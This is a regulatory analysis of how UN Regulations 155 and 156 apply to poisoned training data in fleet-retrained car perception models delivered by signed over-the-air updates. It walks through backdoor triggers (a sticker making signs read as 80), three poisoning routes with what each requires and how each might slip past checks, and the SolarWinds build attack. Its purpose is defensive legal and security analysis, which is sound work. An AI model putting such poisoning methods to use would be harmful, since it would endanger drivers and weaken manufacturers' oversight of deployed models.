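# UN Regulations 155 and 156 and over-the-air updates of perception models retrained on fleet data

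## How a fleet-retrained model reaches the car, and what the two UN regulations govern

Cars with driver assistance use a perception model, a machine-learned component, to recognise speed-limit signs, lane markings and other road users in camera, radar or lidar data. Manufacturers keep improving these models after the sale by collecting images and short sensor recordings from cars on the road, training a new version on them (fleet retraining), and sending it to the cars wirelessly as an over-the-air update. Each update carries a cryptographic signature that lets the car check who released the file and whether anyone has changed it since. But the recordings come from privately owned cars on public roads, and the manufacturer controls neither the cars nor the roads. This raises the question of whether an update that passes every signature check can still carry an attack planted in the field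 data. UN Regulation 155 (R155), on vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 (R156), on software updates, both bear on this question. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for road-vehicle cybersecurity, alongside R155.

### From the road to the signed update

Details differ between manufacturers, but the cycle has the same broad steps.

1. Selection. A car records far more than it can send, so a rule running in the car decides which moments to keep. Typical rules fire when the model's confidence score is low, when camera and radar disagree, or when the driver brakes and the software had no reason to.
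2. Upload. The car saves a few seconds of video with data such as speed, position and time, and sends the clip to the manufacturer's servers, the back end.
3. Filtering. Software at the back end discards duplicates, damaged files and clips that add nothing to what the manufacturer already has.
4. Labelling. Each remaining clip needs a statement of what it shows. People label some clips. A larger model, too heavy to run in a car, often labels the rest, and it has the advantage of hindsight: the frames in which the car is close to a sign settle what the earlier, blurred frames showed.
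5. Retraining. Engineers add the new clips to the existing training set and train a new version of the model.
6. Validation. They test it on clips held back from training, in simulation and in test cars. Some manufacturers also let it run silently in customers' cars, where it produces outputs but has no influence on the driving.
7. Release. The manufacturer packs the new model into an update, signs it and sends it out, usually to a small share of the fleet first. The car checks the signature and installs the file.

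Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such a loop at a computer-vision workshop in 2021. He said Tesla had more than 200 hand-written rules in customers' cars for selecting clips, labelled the clips automatically after upload, and ran new models silently in the fleet over several rounds before release. His account is five years old, and Tesla relies on customers' cars more heavily than most companies, so it is better evidence of the cycle's general steps than of any company's current practice.

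*Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in vehicle design from many small control units, each tied to one function, to a few powerful computers. The older layout hindered efficient over-the-air updates. With the newer one, manufacturers can send cars features such as adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance after the sale.

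In fleet retraining, the model in the car stays fixed between updates, and every car on the same software version has the same model. A model that learned in the car would change on its own, differently in each vehicle, with no release for the manufacturer to sign. Fleet retraining therefore gives the manufacturer a single point at which to inspect a new model before anyone drives with it, but it also means that one bad model reaches the whole fleet.

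### A running example with three ways in

Imagine a manufacturer whose cars read speed-limit signs and pass the reading to the cruise control. When the model's confidence in a reading falls below a set level, the car saves three seconds of video and uploads it. Say that 200,000 such clips arrive each month and that the filter keeps 20,000 of them for training. A larger model at the back end labels most of these with the number on the sign, and every three months the manufacturer sends a retrained model to all its cars. (The manufacturer and the figures are invented.)

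Data poisoning means manipulating training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The crude form makes the model worse at everything, which an ordinary accuracy test has a fair chance of showing. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In the example, the trigger could be a small yellow sticker on the lower edge of a sign, and the hidden behaviour could be to read any sign with that sticker as 80. The model would read signs without the sticker as well as its predecessor did. (Engineers also use "trigger" for the rule that picks clips in the car, which is called the selection rule here.) Poisoning can affect other tasks too. Sghaier and colleagues cite work in which poisoned data let an attacker manipulate a vehicle's trajectory prediction without knowledge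 of the model's internals.

An attacker could get poisoned data into the example manufacturer's training set by three routes, which differ in what the attacker has to control.

In an altered-scene attack, the attacker changes something at the roadside, for example by putting stickers on speed limit signs, and lets other people's cars record it. This requires physical access to a number of signs on roads where the manufacturer's cars are common, but no break-in to any computer. The stickered signs must also satisfy the selection rule, or no car will upload them. The attacker has no direct control over the labels. If the stickers go on 50 signs and the back end correctly labels them 50, the next model gets better at reading stickered 50 signs. To avoid this, the attacker might use a sticker that also misleads the automatic labelling, so that the clips go into training marked 80. Alternatively,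 the attacker might put stickers only on genuine 80 signs. Every label would then be correct, but the model might learn to treat the sticker itself as evidence of an 80. If it did, a sticker put on a 50 sign months later could make the car read it as 80.

In an altered upload, the attacker manipulates the file instead of the sign. The attacker controls a car, or has extracted the credentials a car uses to identify itself to the back end, and sends a clip of a scene that never existed. This requires getting past the car's protections and knowing the upload format. The attacker chooses the picture and may be able to influence the label too, because where automatic labelling relies on later frames or the car's speed, the attacker can also fabricate those. The difficulty is sending enough clips. Twenty fabricated clips among the 20,000 that the filter keeps are only 0.1% of the month's new data,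 and twenty from one car in one week might look odd to anyone who counts clips per car.

With an altered back end, the attacker changes clips or labels where the manufacturer stores them. This requires an employee's account, a position at a labelling contractor or a break-in to the servers. This access is the hardest to get but gives the most control, since the attacker can set image and label together and bypass the filter. R155 lists insider abuse and unauthorised access to back-end servers as threats, but how far its list covers the altered scene and the altered upload is disputed.

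None of these attackers needs the signing key, because the manufacturer's own staff sign the poisoned model without knowing it is poisoned, and the car correctly finds the signature valid.

### Type approval, the two management systems and the software number

Type approval is a national authority's certificate that a vehicle type, rather than an individual car, meets a regulation. The authority often relies on checks by a technical service, a test organisation that works for it. Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), vehicles are of one type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. A retrained perception model normally changes none of these, so it does not by itself create a new type that needs a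 new approval.

To get R155 approval, the manufacturer first obtains a certificate for its Cyber Security Management System (CSMS), its processes for identifying, assessing, testing and monitoring cyber risks to its vehicles during development and production and after production ends. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority may check compliance at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then submits a risk assessment and the protective measures it has taken. The authority or technical service reviews the documents and runs sample tests on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated high. After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the approval documents.

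Both regulations rely more on audits than on tests of the finished product. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes how assessors review a manufacturer's management systems and interview the people involved. Only a vehicle manufacturer can hold an R155 approval, so the regulation applies indirectly to a labelling firm or a supplier of perception software, through security requirements that the manufacturer passes down, for instance by contract.

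The certificate and the approval can also come from different countries. In March 2026 Germany reported that one such case had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that one authority should issue both. The United Kingdom objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal on the authorities' role. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, has collected the working papers that contain the German proposal and the British objection.

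R156 has the same two layers. Its Software Update Management System (SUMS) is the manufacturer's set of processes for assessing, recording and delivering updates. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, gave the aim as ensuring that the software on a vehicle "is and stays compliant with vehicle type approval". Manufacturers had by then begun to add driver-assistance functions to cars already registered. R156 defines software as the part of an electronic control system "that consists of digital data and instruction", according to the copy of the regulation in *un-r156.json* on Glama, a software directory. A model's weights are digital data, so sending out new weights is a software update under R156. The definition does not cover the clips used to train the model, which stay at the back end.

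Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update is compatible with them, and assess for itself whether the update affects any type-approved system or changes functions that the vehicle had at approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also requires the manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the systems affected, whether it sought an approval for the update, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. Like the CSMS certificate, the SUMS certificate lasts at most three years. Existing R156 approvals stay valid when the SUMS certificate expires, but under R155 the lapse of a CSMS certificate counts as a modification of the approval and can lead to its withdrawal.

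The RXSWIN links an update to a particular approval by identifying the software relevant to one type approval under "Regulation X". If the sign reader in the example feeds a driver control assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171, its software version belongs in the register for the R171SWIN. When a software change leads to an extension of that approval or to a new one, the manufacturer must change the number. If the manufacturer concludes that the retrained model does not affect the approval, the number can stay the same. In the original version of R156, the RXSWIN is optional, and a manufacturer that does not store it on the vehicle declares the software versions to the authority.

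### Scope, dates and versions

R155 covers motorcycles and other light vehicles (category L), passenger vehicles (M), goods vehicles (N) and trailers (O) that have at least one electronic control unit. The Vehicle Certification Agency's summary still limits the light vehicles to quads with automated driving, but the current text is broader. R156 covers vehicles that permit software updates in categories M, N and O, as well as agricultural tractors, their trailers and towed equipment. It does not cover motorcycles.

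Both regulations entered into force on 22 January 2021, which allowed countries to grant and accept approvals under them. Each country or bloc decides when to make the approvals compulsory. For cars, vans, lorries and buses in unlimited series, the Vehicle Certification Agency gives these dates for the EU, and its *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) gives those for Great Britain.

| Market | R155 | R156 |
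|---|---|---|
| EU, new types | 6 July 2022 | 6 July 2022 where the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration; 7 July 2024 for the rest |
| EU, existing types and new vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 for new complete vehicles whose manufacturer issues such updates; 7 July 2029 for vehicles finished in several stages |
| Great Britain, new types of complete and base vehicles | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |

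For types of car, goods vehicle or trailer first approved before 1 July 2024, a manufacturer that could show that the type could not have been developed under a cybersecurity management system (CSMS) only had to demonstrate that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. This concession also covers later extensions of those approvals. Some of the cars that now upload clips and receive retrained models will have been approved this way.

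The current R155 is the original version with three supplements, the latest in force since 10 January 2025. In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules, voted 42 to 0 for a new version of R156, the "01 series of amendments" (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). It revises the provisions on the RXSWIN. An adopted amendment takes effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months, and in the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes its transposition (European Commission, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs records that changes to another regulation from the same session took effect on 4 June 2026, so the 01 series probably took effect at about the same time. Existing approvals and certificates under the original text do not yet reflect it. Negotiators are still working out which other regulations should carry RXSWIN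 provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes a draft that would add them to the rules on steering, emergency braking, lane-keeping and driver assistance, the systems that depend most on perception, but not to R155.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed 61 parties applying R156 in April 2026, among them the EU and its member states, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia. China and the United States are not on the list. The United States has not joined the 1958 Agreement and has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. A manufacturer that sells in both the United States and Europe may train one model on clips from both, so a clip recorded by a car in Ohio can influence a model that a car in Germany installs as an R156 update.

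## The view that the cybersecurity regulation already covers manipulated fleet data

On one view, R155 needs no new provision for poisoned training data, because it already obliges manufacturers to find and treat that risk. A carmaker that retrains its sign-recognition model on fleet clips without ever considering what would happen if someone planted manipulated clips would therefore be in breach today. This is an interpretation of the text, and as far as the public record shows, no government, approval authority or trade association has made this argument about poisoned data, although several have taken related positions on AI in general.

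### The duty to assess every relevant risk

This view relies mainly on paragraph 7.3.3 of Regulation 155. In the current text published by UNECE, the manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" covering the individual elements, their interactions with each other and their interactions with any external systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". In the running example, the sign reader is a strong candidate for a critical element because the cruise control acts on its output, and the back end is an external system in any ordinary sense.

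The duty continues after approval. Paragraph 7.2.2.2 requires processes that keep the risk assessment current, so a manufacturer that later starts retraining on fleet data cannot rely on an assessment made before then. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate how it manages dependencies on contracted suppliers and service providers, including the labelling firm, the cloud company that stores the clips and any supplier that trains the model.

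An interpretation document gives assessors clause-by-clause guidance on what to look for. When GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, endorsed the document's first version in 2020, it agreed that the regulation "stands on its own", according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Italy's transport ministry based its 2022 audit guidelines on the version that UNECE adopted that year, and these guidelines support the broad reading in several places. Under them, risk identification should consider "all probable sources of risk", including connected services and dependencies outside the vehicle. A manufacturer fails the requirement if it assesses vehicle types in isolation or treats the assessment as a one-off. Technical changes to the type and new information about threats should both lead to an update.

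Under the guidelines, a manufacturer should consider that capable, well-resourced attackers could subvert its supply chain. The guidelines also acknowledge that a manufacturer may find it hard to impose binding requirements below the second tier (its suppliers' suppliers). If the labelling firm subcontracts to an agency that hires freelancers, the manufacturer's requirements may not bind the person who decides whether a clip shows a 50 or an 80 speed limit sign.

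It is easier to judge whether poisoning is a "relevant" risk now than it was when R155 entered into force. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, lists it among the attacks on AI in automated driving, in addition to the usual IT security issues, and considers it more likely where data or pre-trained models come from external sources. BSI illustrates the attack with a yellow sticky note as the trigger, much like the sticker in the running example. BSI does not grant type approvals, and its description does not bind the authorities that do. Still, a manufacturer that left poisoning out of its assessment would have to explain why a threat that a national agency has publicly described for automated driving is irrelevant to its cars.

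Paragraph 5.1.3 requires the authority to refuse approval if the manufacturer did not perform the exhaustive assessment. The Italian guidelines apply this rule by scoring each requirement 0, 1 or 2, and a single 0 fails the manufacturer whatever its average.

### Annex 5 against the three routes

Part A of Annex 5 lists threats, with examples of how an attacker might carry them out. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations for everything outside it, mainly back-end servers. No row mentions training data, labels or machine learning, so applying the annex to data poisoning means matching the attack to rows written for other purposes.

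In the table, a fit is clear if the row's wording describes what the attacker does, and strained if one of the row's terms must be stretched to cover it. The ratings are an interpretation of the wording, and no authority has issued such a classification.

| Annex 5 row | Altered scene | Altered upload | Altered back end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3: abuse by staff, internet intrusion or physical access, with the back-end server used to attack a vehicle | No fit | Strained fit | Clear fit |
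| 3.1, 3.3, 3.4: the same kinds of access, compromising vehicle data held on the server | No fit | No fit | Clear fit |
| 3.2, 3.5: loss of data in the cloud, unintended sharing | No fit | No fit | No fit |
| 12.3: software manipulated before an intact update process | Strained fit | Strained fit | Strained fit |
| 15.1: innocent person tricked into enabling an attack | Strained fit | Strained fit | Strained fit |
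| 19.3, 20.2: extraction of keys, false identity towards the back end | No fit | Clear fit if the attacker uses extracted credentials | No fit |
| 20.4: falsified driving data | No fit | Strained fit | No fit |
| 27.1: compromised parts or supplies | Strained fit | Strained fit | Strained fit |
| 32.1: manipulated hardware or sensor information | Strained fit | Clear fit if the attacker tampers with the car's hardware | No fit |

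This view is strongest when the data are altered at the back end. An employee who changes labels from 50 to 80 abuses staff privileges on a server and uses the server as a means to attack vehicles, which closely matches the wording of row 1.1. Rows 3.1 to 3.5 concern vehicle data "lost or compromised". The annex adds "data breach" in brackets, which suggests leaks, but its list of possible attack impacts includes a "data integrity breach", so changed labels should also count. Part C lists controls against insider attack (M1) and unauthorised internet access (M2), controls for cloud storage (M4), access control (M8) and logging of access to security functions (M19). A manufacturer that applied these to its training store would have a real defence.

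The annex places these rows under back-end servers "related to vehicles in the field", and the Italian guidelines add that R155 does not cover a company's entire information security system. A manufacturer might therefore still argue that its training computers, which never communicate with a car, belong to general company IT. The argument is weak, because the model those computers produce goes into every car, but an auditor would have to notice the training computers to reject it.

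The annex covers the break-in behind an altered upload better than it covers the altered clip. It lists the extraction of keys, privileged access to the car's systems (row 9.1) and tampering with its hardware, and row 20.2 gives the example of showing a false identity to the manufacturer's back end. Row 20.4 covers falsified driving data, with mileage, speed and direction as examples. That includes the fabricated speed and position sent with the video, but a picture of a sign that does not exist is driving data only in a loose sense.

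The mitigations have a similar gap. M10 requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but the annex has no equivalent requirement for the back end, which also has to decide which messages from vehicles to trust. M7, the mitigation for row 20.4, consists mainly of access control for data and code in the vehicle. It adds that manipulation of sensors or transmitted data "could be mitigated by correlating the data from different sources". This would help in the example, because the back end could compare each label with the speed limit on a digital map, or with other cars' clips of the same sign, and question an 80 where everyone else recorded a 50. But the wording doesn't require such a comparison, and it would find no mismatch if the attacker put stickers only on genuine 80 signs.

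No row clearly covers the altered scene. Row 15.1 is a candidate because it concerns legitimate people who unwittingly help an attack. The drivers who record the stickered signs and the staff who sign the model both do this. But the row's mitigation (M18) is to limit each user's access rights, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of someone who loads malware by mistake.

Row 27.1 concerns "parts or supplies", and its example is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". If a supplier trains the model on poisoned clips, that model might qualify. But the clips themselves are neither hardware nor software, and the car owners who record them are not contracted suppliers. The listed mitigation, M23, is to follow cybersecurity best practice in development, which helps only to the extent that the practice covers training data.

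### Two readings of row 12.3

Row 12.3 comes closest to describing a validly signed update that carries an attack. It covers software that was "manipulated before the update process" and is "therefore corrupted", although the process is intact.

On a narrow reading, the row concerns tampering with finished software. For example, an attacker replaces a file on the machine that assembles a release, or at the supplier that wrote it, and the manufacturer then signs the corrupted version. Several features of the text support this reading. The row refers to manipulated "software", and a video clip is not software even under R156's broad definition. In a poisoning attack, the corruption comes from the training data and nobody alters the model after training, so there is no clean original to compare with the release. The row also appears under "Misuse or compromise of update procedures" and has the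 same mitigation as fabricated updates, secure software update procedures (M16).

The broad reading focuses on the result, which is manipulated software. Training data largely determine how a perception model behaves, so changing the data is a way of manipulating the software. The weights count as software under R156. They are corrupted before the update process begins, and the process then works as intended. Annex 5 also presents its entries as examples of attack methods, so an entry can cover poisoning without describing it exactly. If M16 does not address poisoned data, paragraph 7.3.4 applies, because it requires another appropriate mitigation wherever a listed one is insufficient.

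The narrow reading fits the row's wording better, but the broad reading fits its purpose better, because a misread sign endangers the car's owner just as much if the corruption happened one step earlier. No body appears to have adopted either reading for poisoned training data.

Whether 12.3 includes poisoned data affects what an authority has to prove. Paragraph 5.1.3 requires refusal where the manufacturer did not consider all the risks related to the threats in Part A. If 12.3 does include poisoned data, the authority must refuse approval when the manufacturer left it out. If not, the authority must first establish that poisoning was a relevant risk for that vehicle type. The manufacturer's duty under 7.3.3 exists either way, but it is easier to enforce when the threat is listed.

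### Whether a doctored road sign is a cyber threat

R155 defines cybersecurity as a condition in which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but it does not define "cyber threat". On a strict reading, the definition excludes a sticker on a metal sign, because the sticker involves no computer and the camera that films it works normally. The sign is then part of the environment that the perception model has to handle, like snow or graffiti.

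The rest of the text is less strict. R155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident and does not require the cause to be digital. Row 32.1 includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near the Hall effect sensor at the gearbox, which measures magnetic fields. Neither a magnet nor a sticker on a sign is electronic, but the row concerns "physical manipulation of systems", and the magnet acts on the car itself, whereas the sticker is on public property. The row's mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access (M9), and putting a sticker on a sign requires no access to a car.

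A sticker that confuses the model already running in a car affects only cars that pass the sign, and calling this a cyberattack stretches the definition considerably. In a poisoning attack, the image of the sticker reaches the back end and changes the software that every car later installs. The attack then reaches an electronic component in each vehicle, and the resulting backdoor is a weakness of the vehicle that somebody can exploit. R155 therefore more plausibly covers the altered scene when it poisons a model than when it only deceives one.

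This argument still depends on treating the roadside as a source of risk to the back end. Paragraph 7.3.3 mentions interactions with external systems, and R155 defines a system as a set of components that implements a function. The back end and another customer's car easily meet that definition, but a road sign hardly does, so for the altered scene the argument has to rely on the phrase "any other relevant risk".

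### How much the general duty can achieve

Authorities seem to want manufacturers to look beyond the list in Annex 5. In 2022 Japan's vehicle safety laboratory, NTSEL, reported on a cybersecurity workshop for countries applying the UN agreements. The workshop concluded that R155 works mainly through its requirements on threat analysis and risk assessment, and that Annex 5 should not become the primary focus or a checklist (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, 2022). If manufacturers and auditors follow that conclusion, it matters little that Annex 5 has no row on training data.

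However, the duty to assess a risk is weaker than a duty to prevent it. The interpretation guidance accepts ratings such as "not relevant" or "negligible risks", and a manufacturer may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation. Suppose the manufacturer in the example writes that poisoning through roadside stickers would take many signs and much luck, and rates the risk as negligible. It has then considered the risk. The authority can challenge its reasoning, but R155 sets no minimum defence against poisoned data that the authority could cite.

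The rating also influences later checks, since the sample tests focus on the risks rated high. The Italian guidelines allow at most three days to review the documents for a vehicle type, three for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. They require the cybersecurity expert to have five years' experience in a technical service, a thorough knowledge of R155 and cybersecurity standards, and a 40-hour course on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. They do not require knowledge of machine learning, although outside experts normally assist with the tests. An assessor with that background will probably ask good questions about server access and keys, but is less certain to ask how many clips from one car may enter the training set.

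At least one government does not regard the general wording of R155 as sufficient for every new risk. R155 obliges manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but companies that operate automated vehicles are customers, and in April 2026 the United Kingdom argued that the regulation does not define how to manage the risks they bring. It proposed to address this through Annex 5, according to the working papers in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The private owners whose cars upload clips are customers too. A defender of the current R155 can reply that 7.3.3 already covers both operators and owners, and that new rows in Annex 5 would only make this explicit. But if a government that helps to write the rules thinks operators need their own rows, it is hard to be confident that every authority will interpret the existing rows as covering poisoned clips.

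The negotiators have clarified the annex before. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a supplement that improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats was formally proposed in April 2023, passed with 35 votes in favour and none against, and entered into force on 5 January 2024. The negotiators could also settle the matter without an amendment. R155 requires authorities to tell each other which methods and criteria they use. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, the responsible working party must agree on a common interpretation that all of them then apply.

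So far nobody seems to have started this process for training data. The checklists in the Italian guidelines do not mention AI. Later work on the interpretation document has dealt with other matters, such as the recognition of CSMS certificates from other countries, which France raised in 2023 (report on GlobalAutoRegs). A draft of May 2026 would add guidance on converted vehicles. None of the titles of the 37 documents on R155 that UNECE groups handled in 2023 refers to AI or training data.

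### Who has argued along these lines

A presentation published by ITU (2021), the UN agency for telecommunications, comes closest to this view. It lists the CSMS and the SUMS among the parts of type approval that already address "some of the" risks of AI, including unauthorised access and manipulation, but it does not specifically mention manipulation of training data.

In February 2021, Russia made the broader proposal that GRVA treat AI as software, and therefore as a design feature of the vehicle for which the UN should develop no design requirements. Under this proposal, the audit in the planned assessment method for automated driving (NATM) could cover any risk mitigation. Russia also considered the performance of AI systems impossible to verify. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, disputed this and pointed to statistical methods and black-box tests, which examine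 outputs without looking inside the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), GRVA ran out of time to discuss the proposal further.

In one respect, the statement that AI is software supports the view that R155 already covers manipulated fleet data. If a perception model is software like any other, every duty that applies to vehicle software applies to it too, and a manufacturer cannot avoid those duties by calling the model something new. Russia did not draw that conclusion. It did not mention poisoned data, and it looked to the automated-driving audit for protection, but many of the cars that receive retrained models have only driver assistance.

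Comparing AI with ordinary software also obscures what makes poisoning possible. A reviewer can search a conventional program's source code for a hidden instruction, but a trained model has no such line of code. In conference slides, BSI (2023) attributed "qualitatively new vulnerabilities" to the life cycle of AI systems based on neural networks, and listed their black-box properties and dependence on training data among the causes. Even if AI is software, its secure development has to include control over the training data.

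OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, addressed updates more directly in September 2022, during discussion of a paper from the FIA, the federation of motoring organisations. The discussion turned to online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. OICA's expert supported what he described as GRVA's view, that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. But he cited R156 rather than R155, according to the report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His argument addresses the worry that a model might change without approval, but not the case where a manufacturer submits, in good faith, a new version trained on poisoned clips.

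## The view that a valid signature says nothing about the training data

Another view is that signing only protects a finished file, so a valid signature on a poisoned model is not a failure of signing. The security clauses of R156 mostly protect the same file, so a manufacturer could comply with them and still send out a model with a backdoor. On this view, secure update procedures do not solve the problem of poisoned data. The view is still compatible with a broad reading of R155, which relies on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

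### How signing works and what it proves

Systems differ in detail, but the basic procedure is the same.

1. The manufacturer's release system runs the finished update package through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.
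2. The system combines the hash with the manufacturer's private key, a secret number, to calculate the signature. The private key normally stays in a hardware security module, a device that calculates signatures on request and never releases the key.
3. The manufacturer sends the package and the signature to the car.
4. The car calculates the hash of the package it received. It then uses the manufacturer's public key, which it holds in protected memory, to check that the signature matches this hash. The public key can check signatures but cannot create them.
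5. If the check succeeds, the car installs the package. Otherwise it rejects it.

The procedure depends on keeping the private key secret. *New cybersecurity regulations for vehicles in 2024* (2024), a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), recommends secure hardware and offline storage for keys. Uptane, an open framework for car updates, requires the car to compare signed instructions from two separate sources, so an attacker who steals one key still cannot install software.

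A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the private key signed this package and that the package has not changed since. It does not prove that the contents are safe or that the signer knew everything about them. Suppose the manufacturer in the running example trains its sign reader on 20,000 new clips, twenty of which are fabricated. The new model's hash would differ from the old one's even if all the clips were genuine, because retraining changes the weights, so the hash does not show whether the change was harmful.

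In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that signed updates and provenance records prove an artefact's origin and integrity, but no longer describe a robot that has changed itself by learning after delivery. A fleet-retrained perception model, by contrast, stays fixed between updates, so the signature still matches the weights in the car months later. The gap in this case is that the signature does not show what data the model was trained on before it was signed.

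The proposed remedy is a software gate outside the learned model that compares the effect of each action with limits fixed in advance. It would stop a sign reader from unlocking the doors. It would probably not stop it from reporting a false speed limit of 80, since reporting speed limits is its job and 80 is a normal value.

### Where the protection in R156 begins

R156 has four clauses on the security of updates. Three of them, in paragraph 7.1.3, concern the manufacturer's processes, and the fourth, paragraph 7.2.1.1, concerns the vehicle. The Spanish edition, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has the same clauses under the same numbers, although only UNECE's text is legally binding.

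The 01 series of amendments has applied since 4 June 2026, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The series deals with the RXSWIN, so the security clauses are probably unchanged in substance.

Paragraph 7.1.3.1 requires a process that protects software updates "to reasonably prevent manipulation before the update process is initiated". UNECE's text defines a software update as a "package" but does not define "update process". If the process begins when the manufacturer starts sending out the package, the clause covers the time the finished package spends on a server. It can also cover the build, which turns source code and weights into the package, because interfering there manipulates the update.

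Extending the clause to training data is harder, because a clip that arrives in March is not part of a package that engineers assemble in June. To include the clip, one has to argue that manipulating training data amounts to manipulating the package, which is also the dispute over row 12.3 of R155's Annex 5.

Paragraph 7.1.3.2 requires the manufacturer to protect its update processes against compromise, "including development of the update delivery system". This is the only one of the four clauses that mentions development, and it refers to the system that delivers the software. It covers an attacker who inserts malicious code into the server that sends out updates, but not one who puts stickers on road signs, because the delivery system still works as its developers intended.

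Paragraph 7.1.3.3 of R156 requires appropriate processes for verifying and validating "software functionality and code". This is the most promising clause for anyone who wants R156 to cover poisoning, because it concerns what the software does, whatever route the attacker took. But it applies to the finished software and does not mention the training data. Checking the code helps little because the learned behaviour is in the weights, so the clause's usefulness depends on which functional tests the manufacturer chooses. An authority could still argue that validation which ignores the origin of the data is not "appropriate" for a model trained on clips from thousands of strangers' cars.

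Signing most directly satisfies paragraph 7.2.1.1, which requires protection of the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent their compromise and reasonably prevent invalid updates". The regulation does not define "invalid". Next to authenticity and integrity, the word most naturally means a package that did not come from the manufacturer or was changed in transit, and neither is true of the poisoned model.

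| Clause of R156 | Release file | Build | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1.3.1, manipulation before the update process | Covered | Covered on a reasonable reading | Only if manipulating ingredients counts |
| 7.1.3.2, security of the update process | Covered | Covered where the build is part of the process | Not covered |
| 7.1.3.3, verification and validation | Functionality and code | Only through the result | Only through the result, unless "appropriate" includes checks on data |
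| 7.2.1.1, authenticity and integrity | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

(The ratings are an interpretation of the wording.)

The manufacturer must keep "integrity validation data", such as checksums or hashes, for the software versions of type-approved systems, but has no such duty for datasets. For each update it must also confirm in writing that the update "will be conducted safely and securely", which concerns the installation more than the contents. *UNECE R156*, in the vendor itemis' glossary, explains that a manufacturer must be able to prove which software version runs on which vehicle type. A hash of the released model is enough to identify the version.

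The authority or technical service also tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. A tester might change a few bytes of an update package and check whether the car rejects it. A car that passes this test would correctly accept the poisoned model, because the file is intact.

ISO 24089, on software update engineering for road vehicles, is the standard that the Vehicle Certification Agency names as the closest match to R156, but it does not fill the gap. It sets requirements for the organisation, the individual update project, the infrastructure, the vehicle, the update package and the update campaign. Its infrastructure requirements correspond roughly to R156 paragraphs 7.1.3.1 and 7.1.3.2. Its package requirements correspond roughly to 7.1.3.3, since they include verifying and validating the package's contents before release. However, the standard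 covers assembling and distributing updates and excludes the development of vehicle functions, which in any ordinary sense includes training a sign reader.

*Relationship between UN R155, UN R156 and ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 24089*, from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, cautions against pairing each regulation with a single standard. ISO/SAE 21434 also covers cybersecurity risks that arise in update processes. Because it covers development too, it is the more likely of the two standards to apply to a manufacturer's training data.

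The interpretation document for R156 is unlikely to settle the matter. GlobalAutoRegs describes the guidance as non-mandatory. A 2025 proposal added a mapping between the regulation's requirements and ISO 24089. An April 2026 proposal, which went to the World Forum's June 2026 session, aligns the guidance with the 01 series and covers security measures among other topics.

In 2020 GRVA rejected a clarification proposed by CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection organisations, because interpretation should not indirectly add requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An interpretation document could therefore explain that 7.1.3.1 covers training data only if it already does. Otherwise, the regulation itself would need an amendment. The R156 proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists from September 2025 to May 2026 mainly concern software numbers, vehicles built in several stages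 and the certificates, and training data does not appear in any of their summaries.

### The SolarWinds precedent

An attack on the American software company SolarWinds showed in 2020 that a correctly signed update can be malicious. Thousands of companies and government agencies used its Orion product to manage their networks. The attackers broke into SolarWinds and placed a program on the machine that built Orion. CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated the attack, reported that the program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Developers who looked at the source code afterwards saw nothing unusual.

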